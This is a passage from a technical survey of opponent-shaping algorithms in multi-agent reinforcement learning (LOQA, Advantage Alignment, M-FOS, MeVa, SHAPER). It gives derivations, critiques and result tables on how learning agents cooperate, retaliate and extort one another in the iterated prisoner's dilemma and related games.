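An ordinary policy gradient treats the co-player's policy as independent of the agent's parameters. Under LOQA's assumption it depends on them, which adds a second term to the gradient:

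∇₁V₁ = E[ Σ A₁(t) × (∇₁ log π₁(t) + ∇₁ log π₂(t)) ]

A₁(t) is the agent's advantage at step t, and π₁(t) and π₂(t) are the probabilities of the actions the two agents took at that step. The second term changes the agent's later responses so that the co-player's action becomes more valuable to the co-player if it turned out well for the agent, and less valuable if it turned out badly for the agent.

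To estimate this term, LOQA uses the rewards the co-player received over the rest of the game as the value of the action it took. A neural network estimates the values of the other actions, and LOQA treats these estimates as constants. The calculation needs only first derivatives and games the agents have already played.

The method cannot influence a co-player whose actions don't depend on their values, such as one that always defects. It also needs a list of separate actions to normalise over, so it doesn't extend easily to continuous choices such as prices or quantities.

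### How much computing time LOQA saves

Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA mostly in self-play, but also against up to 10,000 stored earlier versions of the agent. In the IPD with one round of memory, it learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. Its 4,500 updates each used 2,048 games of 50 rounds, or about 460 million rounds altogether. POLA simulated 60 million rounds for a single update in the IPD with full memory, so LOQA's whole training run used fewer rounds than eight of those updates. This comparison is rough because the two policies had different memories. Even so, 460 million rounds would be far too many to play with human partners.

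LOQA's cooperation probabilities stopped short of 0 and 1. One reason is that a softmax can't output exactly 0 or 1. The other is that, as Aghajohari and colleagues observed, once the agents had trained enough to cooperate in nearly every round, they became less likely to retaliate against a defection. An agent that no longer meets defectors gets little practice at responding to them, so longer training can make it easier to exploit.

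In the Coin Game, the main comparison was with POLA.

| | LOQA | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on a 3×3 grid | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Average reward per step against a constant defector | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Runs that met the strictest standard on larger grids | All up to 6×6, two of three at 7×7 | None |

Two LOQA agents averaged about 0.30 per step on the small grid, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators get. The paper's appendix gives a training time of only 15 minutes for this game, probably because those runs used a much smaller batch.

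Larger grids are harder because an agent has to make several moves in the right direction to retaliate, and random exploration seldom produces such a sequence. The strictest standard required good returns both in self-play and against a constant defector, after adjusting for the longer distances. LOQA reached every standard at least ten times faster than POLA and M-FOS. However, Aghajohari and colleagues ran only three seeds per method. They also used the published settings for POLA and M-FOS at every grid size, while giving LOQA a larger batch than in its small-grid league, so better tuning of POLA and M-FOS might have narrowed the gap.

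The time saved is computing time. A policy like tit-for-tat can easily meet both parts of the standard, and nobody searched for a co-player that could exploit LOQA in these experiments.

### Deriving Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own return and that it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The first assumption matters because an agent can only shape a co-player that adjusts to changes in its values.

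The derivation begins with LOQA's second term and simplifies it in four steps.

1. The logarithm of a softmax is βQ₂ minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. Dropping the normalising sum leaves β × A₁(k) × ∇₁Q₂(k) for the co-player's action at step k.
2. Q₂(k) is the co-player's current reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The derivation treats the current reward as fixed, so only the value of the next state depends on the agent's parameters.
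3. The agent's influence on that value follows from the ordinary policy gradient formula, with the co-player's advantages in place of the agent's own. Each later step t contributes A₂(t) × ∇₁ log π₁(t).
4. Every term now multiplies one of the agent's earlier advantages, A₁(k), by one of the co-player's later advantages, A₂(t). Collecting the terms by the later step t gives a single weight for the agent's action at that step.

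The result is a policy gradient in which a modified advantage replaces the agent's own:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over k < t of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, relative to its expectations. The agent learns to favour actions that help the co-player when the sum is positive, and actions that hurt the co-player when it is negative.

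| Agent's past advantages | Co-player's current advantage | Effect of the added term on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Raises it |
| Positive | Negative | Lowers it |
| Negative | Positive | Lowers it |
| Negative | Negative | Raises it |

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the agent has just taken an action with an advantage of −0.4 for itself and +1 for the co-player. A naive learner would make this action less likely. If the agent's advantages were +1 in the last step and +0.5 in the step before, the discounted sum is

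0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.305

and the modified advantage is

−0.4 + 0.9 × 1.305 × 1 = 0.77

so the agent makes the generous action more likely. If the two past advantages had been −1 and −0.5, the modified advantage would be −0.4 − 1.17 = −1.57, and the agent would learn to withhold the favour much faster than a naive learner.

Applying the discount factors exactly through the four steps would give all past advantages equal weight, so the published formula's stronger discounting of older steps is a modelling choice. In their code, Duque and colleagues mostly replaced this discounting with the plain sum of past advantages divided by the number of steps so far, including the current one, because this worked better. If the two past steps in the example were the whole history, that version would give −0.4 + 1.5/3 = +0.1 after good treatment and −0.9 after bad treatment. The signs are the same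 as with the published formula, but the response is weaker.

Advantages are measured against expectations, so steady behaviour earns little credit. Counting only the current round of the IPD, a co-player that cooperates 95% of the time gives the agent an advantage of +0.1 when it cooperates and −1.9 when it defects. For a co-player that cooperates 5% of the time, the figures are +1.9 and −0.1. A habitual defector could therefore earn a lot of goodwill with a rare cooperative move. The many small negative advantages from its defections cancel this out on average, but an exploiter might be able to time its moves so that the goodwill is highest when it matters most, a possibility the published experiments do not test.

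### What the method needs to know

To calculate A₂, the agent trains a second critic, a neural network that estimates the co-player's values from the co-player's rewards. The agent therefore has to observe those rewards during training. Lee and colleagues note that both LOQA and Advantage Alignment need information about the co-player at every update. If training stops and the agent plays a fixed policy, it no longer needs the second critic, but it also can't adapt to a new co-player.

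The method adds little computation to ordinary learning, since the agent only needs the second critic and a multiplication. The modified advantage also works with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. This has made the method practical for much larger networks, including the language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which a later section covers. In the Coin Game, Duque and colleagues trained their agents in 30 minutes on an A100, so the method wasn't obviously faster than LOQA where both apply. Its main practical benefit is handling continuous actions, which it can do because it never computes the normalising sum.

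With more than two agents, the formula adds up all the co-players' current advantages and multiplies the total by the same sum of the agent's past advantages. The sum of past advantages doesn't record who caused the good or bad outcomes, so if one co-player harms the agent, the added term pushes the agent to act against all of them. The Reciprocator instead keeps a separate balance with each co-player.

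### The theorems on LOLA, LOQA and equilibria

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term can also be written as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, though it pairs different time steps and weights them by how often each situation occurs. The proof assumes that the co-player's parameters can change the log-probability of every action in every state independently. No policy satisfies this exactly, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must sum to one. The theorem is good evidence that the methods share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that their updates are interchangeable.

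Advantage Alignment is more closely related to LOQA, whose shaping term is the same except that it multiplies each past advantage by 1 − π₂, the estimated probability that the co-player would have chosen a different action. This factor comes from the normalising sum that Advantage Alignment drops. Because of it, LOQA does little to influence choices that are already nearly certain. For example, when the co-player's action had a probability of 0.95, LOQA gives that step a twentieth of the weight that Advantage Alignment does.

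A third theorem states that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. If the agents' policies form an equilibrium, the added term is zero and the update leaves them there. LOLA lacks this property, as the tandem game showed.

The proof is incomplete for equilibria in which agents randomise. It assumes that every action an agent uses in equilibrium has zero advantage, which is true when the agents don't randomise. When they do, the advantage is zero only after averaging over the other agent's moves, but the update uses advantages for particular pairs of moves, which may not be zero.

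Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because agents that reach permanent mutual defection stay there. It also doesn't show that agents will find an equilibrium or return to one after a small disturbance. An equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to another fixed policy, so preserving it doesn't protect an agent from an exploiter that varies its play to influence what the agent learns.

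### Results in the Coin Game and the Negotiation Game

Duque and colleagues trained ten agents in the IPD with full memory, and these learned policies close to tit-for-tat. They then tested fixed, fully trained agents in a Coin Game league. The table gives average rewards per step over ten training runs of each learned agent.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
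| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always defects | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Advantage Alignment did about as well as LOQA. Against a constant defector, it lost 0.08 per step compared with mutual defection, far less than an unconditional cooperator loses. The defector got 0.15, more than it gets against another defector but only about half of what it could get by using Advantage Alignment itself. A defector can therefore still exploit these agents slightly, but it would do better by switching to Advantage Alignment. The agents also took little advantage of unconditional cooperators, which got 0.31 against them and 0.35 against each other.

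Lee and colleagues later tried to reproduce both LOQA and Advantage Alignment, with mixed results, as the section on head-to-head comparisons describes.

The Negotiation Game tests continuous choices. Two agents each claim between 0 and 5 units of every item. An agent's reward for an item is its claim times the value it places on the item, divided by the sum of the two claims or by 5, whichever is larger. Every item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other.

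If both agents claim 5 of everything, each averages 1.5 per item. If each claims 5 of what it values more and nothing of the rest, each averages 2.5. If only one agent limits its claims this way and the other claims 5 of everything, the first averages 1.25 and the other 2.75. These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. The reported scores are these averages divided by 5, so mutual greed scores 0.30 and full cooperation 0.50.

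| Agent | Co-player | Agent's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPO with summed rewards | PPO with summed rewards | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| PPO with summed rewards | PPO | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Advantage Alignment | PPO | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always claims everything | 0.28 | 0.34 |

PPO agents trained on summed rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. The summed-reward agents never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents learned to retaliate, and scored at most 0.02 less than under mutual greed.

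The scores fall short of Duque and colleagues' conclusion that their agents solve this dilemma. Two Advantage Alignment agents gained only a quarter of the possible improvement over mutual greed. A co-player that claimed everything scored 0.34 against them, almost as much as the 0.35 it would have got by adopting their method. The agents resist exploitation, but they give a greedy co-player very little reason to change. Training was also unstable, so Duque and colleagues selected the version of each agent with the best return during training instead of the last one, which probably makes the scores look better than those of a typical run.

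### Seven agents and a shared orchard

The largest test was Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes. As in Harvest, a bush that the agents strip bare never grows apples again. Each agent sees an image of a small part of the map and has to remember what the others have done.

Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents, which Duque and colleagues call exploiters. The greedy agents come with Melting Pot, which is older than Advantage Alignment, so nobody had trained them to beat Advantage Alignment. The scores below are the average rewards of the five copies, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps gets 1.

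| Training method | First scenario | Second scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Duque and colleagues implemented the PPO agents themselves, but none of the methods supplied with Melting Pot averaged above 0.94 either. Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, Duque and colleagues trained ten agents, selected the best and evaluated it 100 times. The result therefore shows what the method can achieve, but not how often a single training run succeeds. If only one run in ten worked, getting a good agent would take 240 hours of training instead of 24.

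During training, five copies of the current agent also played with two earlier versions of it, the same split as in the test. This probably helped prepare the agent for a group in which two members behave differently.

The agents' learned behavior depended on β, the weight of the added term. At β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, the agents guarded bushes by firing a beam at anyone who came close, and they harvested their own bush with some restraint. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. These agents earned the highest collective reward when playing with each other but did badly in the test because greedy agents could exploit them.

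The bush-guarding agents earned the score of 1.63 by keeping others out, which looks more like defending territory than returning favours. The results for β = 2 also show that a shaping method doesn't automatically protect its user. Putting more weight on the co-players' advantages increased cooperation but made the user less secure. Choosing the best weight would require knowing roughly how greedy the other agents will be.

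### An early bias towards cooperation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) proposes an additional explanation of why Advantage Alignment finds cooperation. It applies the method to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies and investors make decisions over 100 years. A company can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits every company.

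The original simulation was not much of a dilemma, since even very strong rewards for environmental spending didn't change the outcome. The researchers proved for a simplified version that a dilemma exists only if spending is effective enough to be worthwhile for the group but not for a single company. After testing several values, they multiplied the effectiveness of spending by 70 in the full simulation.

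With five companies and three investors, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with environmental incentives. They reached the same final climate risk while spending less on reducing it, because they spent mainly when the risk was rising. They also shared the cost among companies and distributed investment more evenly.

The explanation concerns errors in the critic. If its estimates were exact, an agent's past advantages would average zero. But the critic learns from past play, so while the agent's returns are improving, the critic's estimates lag behind and are too low. The agent then keeps doing better than expected, and its past advantages are positive on average. Let b be the average of the discounted sum in the formula. For two agents, the modified advantage splits into

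A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγb × A₂(t) + βγ × [past sum − b] × A₂(t)

The last part rewards or punishes the co-player depending on how the game has gone. The middle part adds a share of the co-player's advantage regardless of what the co-player has done. When βγb = 1, the first two parts together equal the learning signal of an agent whose reward is the sum of both agents' rewards. As the critic catches up, b falls to zero and the middle part disappears.

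A critic that is slightly too pessimistic would make the agent cooperate for a while even with a co-player that never reciprocates. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives the co-player 2, so the middle part makes cooperation attractive once βγb exceeds 1/2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an average advantage of δ per step adds up to b = 9δ over a long game, so the critic's error has to exceed only about 0.06 points per step.

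If this account is right, the method is fast partly because its early phase resembles summed-reward learning, before the agents have learned to influence each other. In self-play both agents have the bias, so it can get them past the point where naive learners would start to defect. A co-player without the bias could exploit an agent during this phase. The resulting losses should be temporary, unlike those of an agent that keeps learning from summed rewards, but tests of fully trained agents don't measure them.

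The bias can't be the whole explanation. In Duque and colleagues' investment experiments, PPO agents trained on summed rewards found good policies with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, while Advantage Alignment continued to work with up to ten agents. The researchers suspect that summed rewards make it too hard for each agent to tell which results it caused. Network sharing may also have helped Advantage Alignment, since its companies all shared one network and its investors shared another, while the PPO agents had separate networks. Sharing made training more stable for Advantage Alignment but hurt PPO, so the researchers compared each method in its better form. They did not add greedy outsiders to the trained groups, so the results don't show whether those groups can be exploited.

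The argument also depends on returns rising. In a social dilemma they can fall, for example when two naive learners in the IPD drift from random play, worth −1.5 per round, towards mutual defection at −2. A lagging critic would then overestimate returns, which would make b negative, and the middle part would make each agent favour actions that hurt the other. The critic's starting values could matter for the same reason. A critic that starts near zero underestimates returns when all payoffs are positive and overestimates them when all payoffs are negative, even if the two games' payoffs differ only by a constant.

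The investment study gives a mathematical argument that the bias exists but doesn't isolate its effect in an experiment. Researchers could isolate it by subtracting the average from the past advantages at every update, which would remove the unconditional part and keep the reciprocal part. If the agents then took much longer to cooperate, or stopped cooperating, the early bias would explain much of the speed that the method's users have credited to shaping.

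## Learning to influence another agent over many of its updates

LOLA forecasts only one learning step of its co-player, and the two-parameter model of the IPD shows that this can be too few steps to make reciprocating worthwhile. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability y = 0.5 and, after each match of many rounds, moves y by a tenth of its gradient, 2a − 1. If the agent always returns cooperation in the current match (a = 1) instead of never doing so (a = 0), it loses 0.5 per round. In the next match y is then 0.6 instead of 0.4. For an agent that never reciprocates again, this is worth 0.4 per round, which is less than it lost in the current match.

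But the higher y also carries over to later matches. It falls by 0.1 per match once the agent stops reciprocating, so the agent benefits from six more matches with some cooperation in the first case and only four in the second. The total difference is 2.2, more than four times the loss.

With 100 matches ahead of it, the agent can do better still by following a plan in three stages.

| Matches | a | y | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
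|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 6–97 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 98–100 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0.8 | −0.20 | −2.90 |

Over the whole run, the agent averages −0.53 and the co-player −1.99. The agent benefits from the last stage because the co-player takes several matches to stop cooperating, and by then the game is over.

### A game whose steps are whole matches

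M-FOS, the method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, turns the search for such plans into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It defines an outer game in which each step is a whole match. The state is the policies both agents used in the last match, the action is the agent's policy for the next match, and the reward is the agent's score in that match. The co-player's learning algorithm determines how the state changes.

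Training repeats the following loop.

1. Both agents start with new random policies.
2. They play a match.
3. The co-player updates its policy with its own algorithm, while M-FOS's outer policy chooses the agent's next policy.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 100 matches, which make up one lifetime.
5. The outer policy's parameters change so as to raise the agent's total score over a lifetime.

M-FOS never differentiates through the co-player's update, so it needs neither second derivatives nor a model of how the co-player learns. It does need information about the co-player, however. In the IPD, the outer policy receives the co-player's exact cooperation probabilities from the last match. In the Coin Game, where both policies are neural networks, an outer network processes records of the last match and passes a vector to a second network that plays the game. According to Lee and colleagues, those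 records include the co-player's rewards.

Training also requires a co-player that researchers can reset and rerun thousands of times. This is easy with a simulated learner, but no human partner or rival company would agree to it.

### Scores against naive learners and LOLA

The M-FOS paper trained the outer policy with PPO and, separately, with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly makes random changes to the policy and keeps the best of 2,048 variants. The scores below are averages per round of the IPD.

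| Co-player | M-FOS (PPO) | Co-player's score | M-FOS (genetic) | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 | −1.52 | −0.67 | −1.86 |

M-MAML, a baseline built for the comparison, learns a good starting policy and then updates it naively. The paper's main results use the better optimiser for each pairing, so the exploitation of LOLA described earlier comes only from the genetic algorithm, whereas M-FOS and LOLA cooperated under PPO. One successful attack is enough to show that LOLA is exploitable, but finding it evidently depended on the attacker's optimiser.

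M-FOS's play against the naive learner resembles the three-stage plan. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner can't adjust fully in one update, so its replies are always somewhat out of date. This lag lets M-FOS push the learner's score below −2, which no fixed extortion policy could do to a co-player that had found its best response.

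To remove this advantage, the researchers also trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two agents' payoffs fell close to a straight line, a pattern characteristic of zero-determinant extortion. If the co-player cooperated in every round, it got about −1.58, and M-FOS's gain over mutual defection was about three times the co-player's.

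M-FOS can lose to a co-player that commits first. In a version of Chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, LOLA tends to drive straight after its first update, whatever the other driver does. M-FOS had to start from a random policy, so its best remaining option was to swerve, and it averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

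### How the self-play curriculum produces cooperation

Two M-FOS agents that train against each other are independent learners in the outer game, so they could fall into mutual defection there, just as naive learners do in the original game. The researchers therefore introduced self-play gradually. M-FOS trained only against naive learners at first, then faced copies of itself with a probability that rose slowly to one. Pairs trained this way averaged −1.01 each in the IPD, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat.

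The early phase of training against naive learners probably helps because it teaches the agent to reward cooperation and punish defection. When the agent then meets a copy that does the same, neither can keep extorting the other, and both gain by offering better terms.

These results come from separate policies, because M-FOS was trained anew for each kind of co-player. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) even describes training against naive learners and training in self-play as two different algorithms. The scores therefore don't show that a single M-FOS agent would distinguish a weak learner from an equal and treat each accordingly.

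### Learning the value of a pair of policies

M-FOS can replace its whole policy between two matches. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, object that such an agent learns to act rather than to learn, and that it beats naive learners and LOLA partly through abrupt changes. Their method, MeVa, moves in small steps like an ordinary learner but follows a different gradient. It trains a network to estimate the long-run value of a pair of policies x:

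V(x) = current payoff + γ V(x after both agents' next updates)

Each agent then follows the gradient of its own V instead of the gradient of its current payoff. With γ = 0 this is naive learning, and a γ closer to 1 takes more future updates into account. Cooijmans and colleagues illustrated the effect with a game that has two stable outcomes, one of which both players prefer. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is nearer to their starting point. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached the better outcome from every starting point they tried.

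In the IPD, MeVa scored −0.55 against a naive learner, which got −2.00, so small steps are enough for extortion. Two MeVa agents scored −1.05 each. LOLA did slightly better than MeVa, scoring −1.03 to MeVa's −1.15. MeVa has to observe the co-player's parameters, and its value network takes both policies as input, which becomes impractical when those policies are large neural networks.

### SHAPER and two kinds of memory

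To influence a learner, an agent needs two kinds of memory, called history and context in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023). History covers the current match and lets the agent retaliate against a defection. Context covers earlier matches and shows how the co-player is changing. M-FOS divides these between its two networks, while SHAPER, the paper's proposed method, uses a single recurrent network that chooses the moves directly. SHAPER keeps its memory from one match to the next and clears it only at the end of a lifetime. For the IPD, it has 1,104 parameters, compared with 5,360 in the paper's version of M-FOS.

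Khan and colleagues tested the effect of context by stopping the co-player's learning after two matches of the IPD. From then on, the shaper gains nothing more from teaching and should exploit whatever policy the co-player was left with. SHAPER adapted to the change and scored −0.8 on average, while a version without context continued its usual strategy and scored −1.25.

They also cleared SHAPER's memory after every match in matching pennies. With two rounds per match, its winnings dropped from 0.5 per round to zero. With 100 rounds, it still won 0.5 per round, because a long match gives the agent enough time to work out the co-player's current policy. Memory of earlier matches is therefore most useful when matches are short.

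Co-players usually learn from a batch of matches played in parallel, but each copy of SHAPER's memory records only one of those matches. Khan and colleagues let every copy mix in the average of all the others. This sped up M-FOS in the IPD but made little difference to SHAPER.

In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds per match, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round against naive learners that used PPO, and the learners averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 against them, and they averaged −2.3. SHAPER's co-players cooperated in nearly every round while it defected, and they scored 0.8 less per round than they would have under mutual defection.

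### Larger grid games

M-FOS had already done well against a naive learner in the Coin Game, but Khan and colleagues found two problems with this test. One, also seen in the Reciprocator experiments, was that an experienced agent takes the coins first and keeps a beginner from learning. They fixed this by centring each agent's view of the grid on that agent, and checked that beginners could then learn against experienced players.

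The other problem is that the Coin Game hardly requires memory. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, one agent has almost certainly just tried to take the other's coin. The Good Shepherd, a related method with a memoryless policy, could therefore exploit naive learners about as well as SHAPER.

The harder test, IPD in the Matrix, is played on an 8×8 grid, and each agent sees only part of it. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then fire a beam at each other to trigger a round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with probability 1/4. The table gives average rewards per match against a naive learner.

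| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Naive learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Here the naive learner gained almost as much from SHAPER's influence as SHAPER did, and it gained more than its partner when paired with two of the other methods. The scores barely changed when the learner had 1,000 matches to adapt.

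In the first 20 matches of this game, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner could collect little except cooperate coins, received some reward for using them, and came to prefer them. SHAPER thus achieved cooperation by taking the coins the learner needed to defect, rather than by playing tit-for-tat. This method is possible only in games where one agent can use up another's options.

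### Slow training, quick adaptation

After a slower training phase, SHAPER and M-FOS change a co-player's behaviour within one lifetime, without further updates to their own parameters. In the grid game, SHAPER needed about 20 matches to do this, and it could react to a co-player with frozen parameters within a few.

The outer training that makes this possible is extremely slow. For the IPD, Khan and colleagues used evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and shift its parameters towards the more successful ones. They list 5,000 generations of 1,000 copies. If each copy plays one lifetime of 100 matches, each with 100 rounds, the total is 50 billion rounds, not counting matches played in parallel. LOQA's whole training run in the IPD used about 460 million. In the grid game, the outer training took about five days on eight graphics processors.

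Policy gradients need less experience than evolution strategies in many problems, but M-FOS trained with PPO, a policy gradient method, scored hardly better than a naive learner in the grid game. Estimating the gradient requires identifying which of thousands of moves changed a co-player's later learning, whereas an evolution strategy only compares total scores.

Fung and colleagues studied how the cost grows with the size of the game. They replaced M-FOS's neural networks with tables and trained the outer policy with R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the highest possible reward for anything it hasn't tried often enough. Its known guarantee is that, with high probability, the policy falls more than ε short of the best one in at most about

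S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In the outer game, both numbers are enormous.

Let N be the number of states times the number of actions in the original game. Each agent's policy is then a table of N numbers. If each number can take k values, there are k^N possible tables for the agent to choose from. With n agents, the outer game has k^(nN) states, so the cost grows roughly as

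k^((2n + 1)N)

The IPD with one round of memory has five states and two actions, so N = 10. For two agents and k = 10, the bound is on the order of 10⁵⁰.

If the outer policy instead takes the last h steps of play as input, there are N^(nh) possible histories, and the resources needed grow as N^(2nh) × k^N. Because h is in the exponent, giving the policy a longer view of the co-player's learning also increases the resources needed exponentially.

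Fung and colleagues tested this second formula in one-round matching pennies, where N = 2 and n = 2, so each additional remembered round should multiply the learning time by 2⁴ = 16. The learning times they measured with two, three and four remembered rounds were consistent with this. But they had to simplify the outer action to a single move, and the version that observes whole policies didn't fit in computer memory even for this tiny game.

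The bound describes the worst case for a method that must try every combination separately. Neural networks can generalise between similar policies, which is why M-FOS and SHAPER work in games where the table method is infeasible. The analysis also covers only the shaping of naive learners. It explains why the amount of outer training needed grows so quickly, but it can't predict how long SHAPER will take in a given game.

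An agent can use the same outer training with all the learners it later meets, provided they resemble those it trained with. Lee and colleagues point out that M-FOS and SHAPER need retraining for each new game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* adds that the many training episodes required would be unacceptable where mistakes can kill people, as in driving.

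### When only some agents can shape others

M-FOS maximises its own total score against every co-player, so how fairly it treats a co-player depends on how well that co-player can resist exploitation. It exploits naive learners because they accept any terms slightly better than defection. It cooperates with copies of itself because they reject such terms.

The IPD scores roughly indicate how this would affect a mixed population. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each M-FOS agent knows which kind of co-player it faces and uses the policy trained for it. As M-FOS spreads from a single agent to everyone, the average score of M-FOS agents falls from −0.51 to −1.01 because they have fewer naive learners to exploit. The average score of the remaining naive learners falls from −1.98 to −2.14, while the population average rises from −1.98 to −1.01.

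At every stage, M-FOS agents outscore naive learners by more than a point per round. Fixed extortioners stop spreading once they meet each other too often, but M-FOS avoids this problem if it cooperates with other M-FOS agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that a world full of M-FOS agents would be highly cooperative. It also warns that self-defence might come to require ever more computation, leaving those who lack it open to extortion, and that a still more elaborate method might learn to exploit M-FOS.

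The optimistic part of this argument assumes that shapers from different sources would cooperate. Khan and colleagues trained several shapers against naive learners and then paired them in IPD in the Matrix. Two SHAPER agents scored 16.5 each. When SHAPER was paired with M-FOS, they scored only 7.3 and 5.1, about as little as two naive learners, and two Good Shepherds scored zero. Cooperation among M-FOS agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence that agents whose owners trained them separately would cooperate.

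In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) placed SHAPER agents and naive learners in groups of three to five. In the IPD, total welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. When there were more shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total welfare fell. In snowdrift, where one cooperator is enough, additional shapers helped because they agreed on which naive learner would cooperate.

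Shapers had the most trouble in games where a majority must cooperate. In groups of three, two shapers divided the roles, one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate. The shapers in each group had evolved together and never met those from other groups, so even their successes may depend on habits that unfamiliar agents wouldn't share.

Owners who want a shaper to treat weaker learners fairly can change its reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that M-FOS led every co-player tested to full cooperation when its reward was the average of both agents' scores. Unlike an ordinary learner with a summed reward, a shaper can teach a defector to cooperate by threatening to retaliate.

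Shaping doesn't always lead to mutual cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the researchers rewarded a language-model shaper with the sum of both payoffs, and it cooperated while its co-player defected. All runs reached mutual cooperation only after the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation above its payoff for any other outcome.

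## How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

M-FOS agents extort naive learners but cooperate with copies of themselves, provided that their training moves gradually from naive learners to copies. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) explain why this order works. Playing against naive learners gives an agent an incentive to learn extortion. When two agents that have learned it meet, each makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, so both become more cooperative. In a population that mixes naive learners with more far-sighted agents, an agent has both incentives at once.

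### Why two extortioners begin to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues studied the IPD using exact gradients and policies that remember one round. They add 2 to the usual payoffs, so each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The IPD scores below use this scale unless stated otherwise.

A learning-aware agent takes its co-player's future updates into account. Such agents learned to extort naive learners even when they started from constant defection. The policies they learned were close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, while random policies were not.

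The researchers then let two of these extortioners learn against each other. Neither changes its policy between matches as a naive learner would, so the other has no such learning to influence. Each therefore follows its ordinary gradient.

A small model shows why this can lead to cooperation. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability a after its co-player cooperated and with probability d after its co-player defected. Its reciprocity is r = a − d. If an agent cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds, its average payoff is

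2d + (2r − 1)x

where d and r describe the co-player. As under Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, the agent gains by cooperating more if r is above 1/2.

An agent with a = 5/7 and d = 0 extorts with a factor of 3. Two such agents end up defecting against each other and get nothing, but each has a reciprocity of 5/7, so each gives the other a reason to cooperate. In the table, both agents move by a tenth of their gradient at every update.

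| Update | Cooperation after cooperation (a) | Cooperation after defection (d) | Each agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The agents finish with generous tit-for-tat, forgiving about a third of defections.

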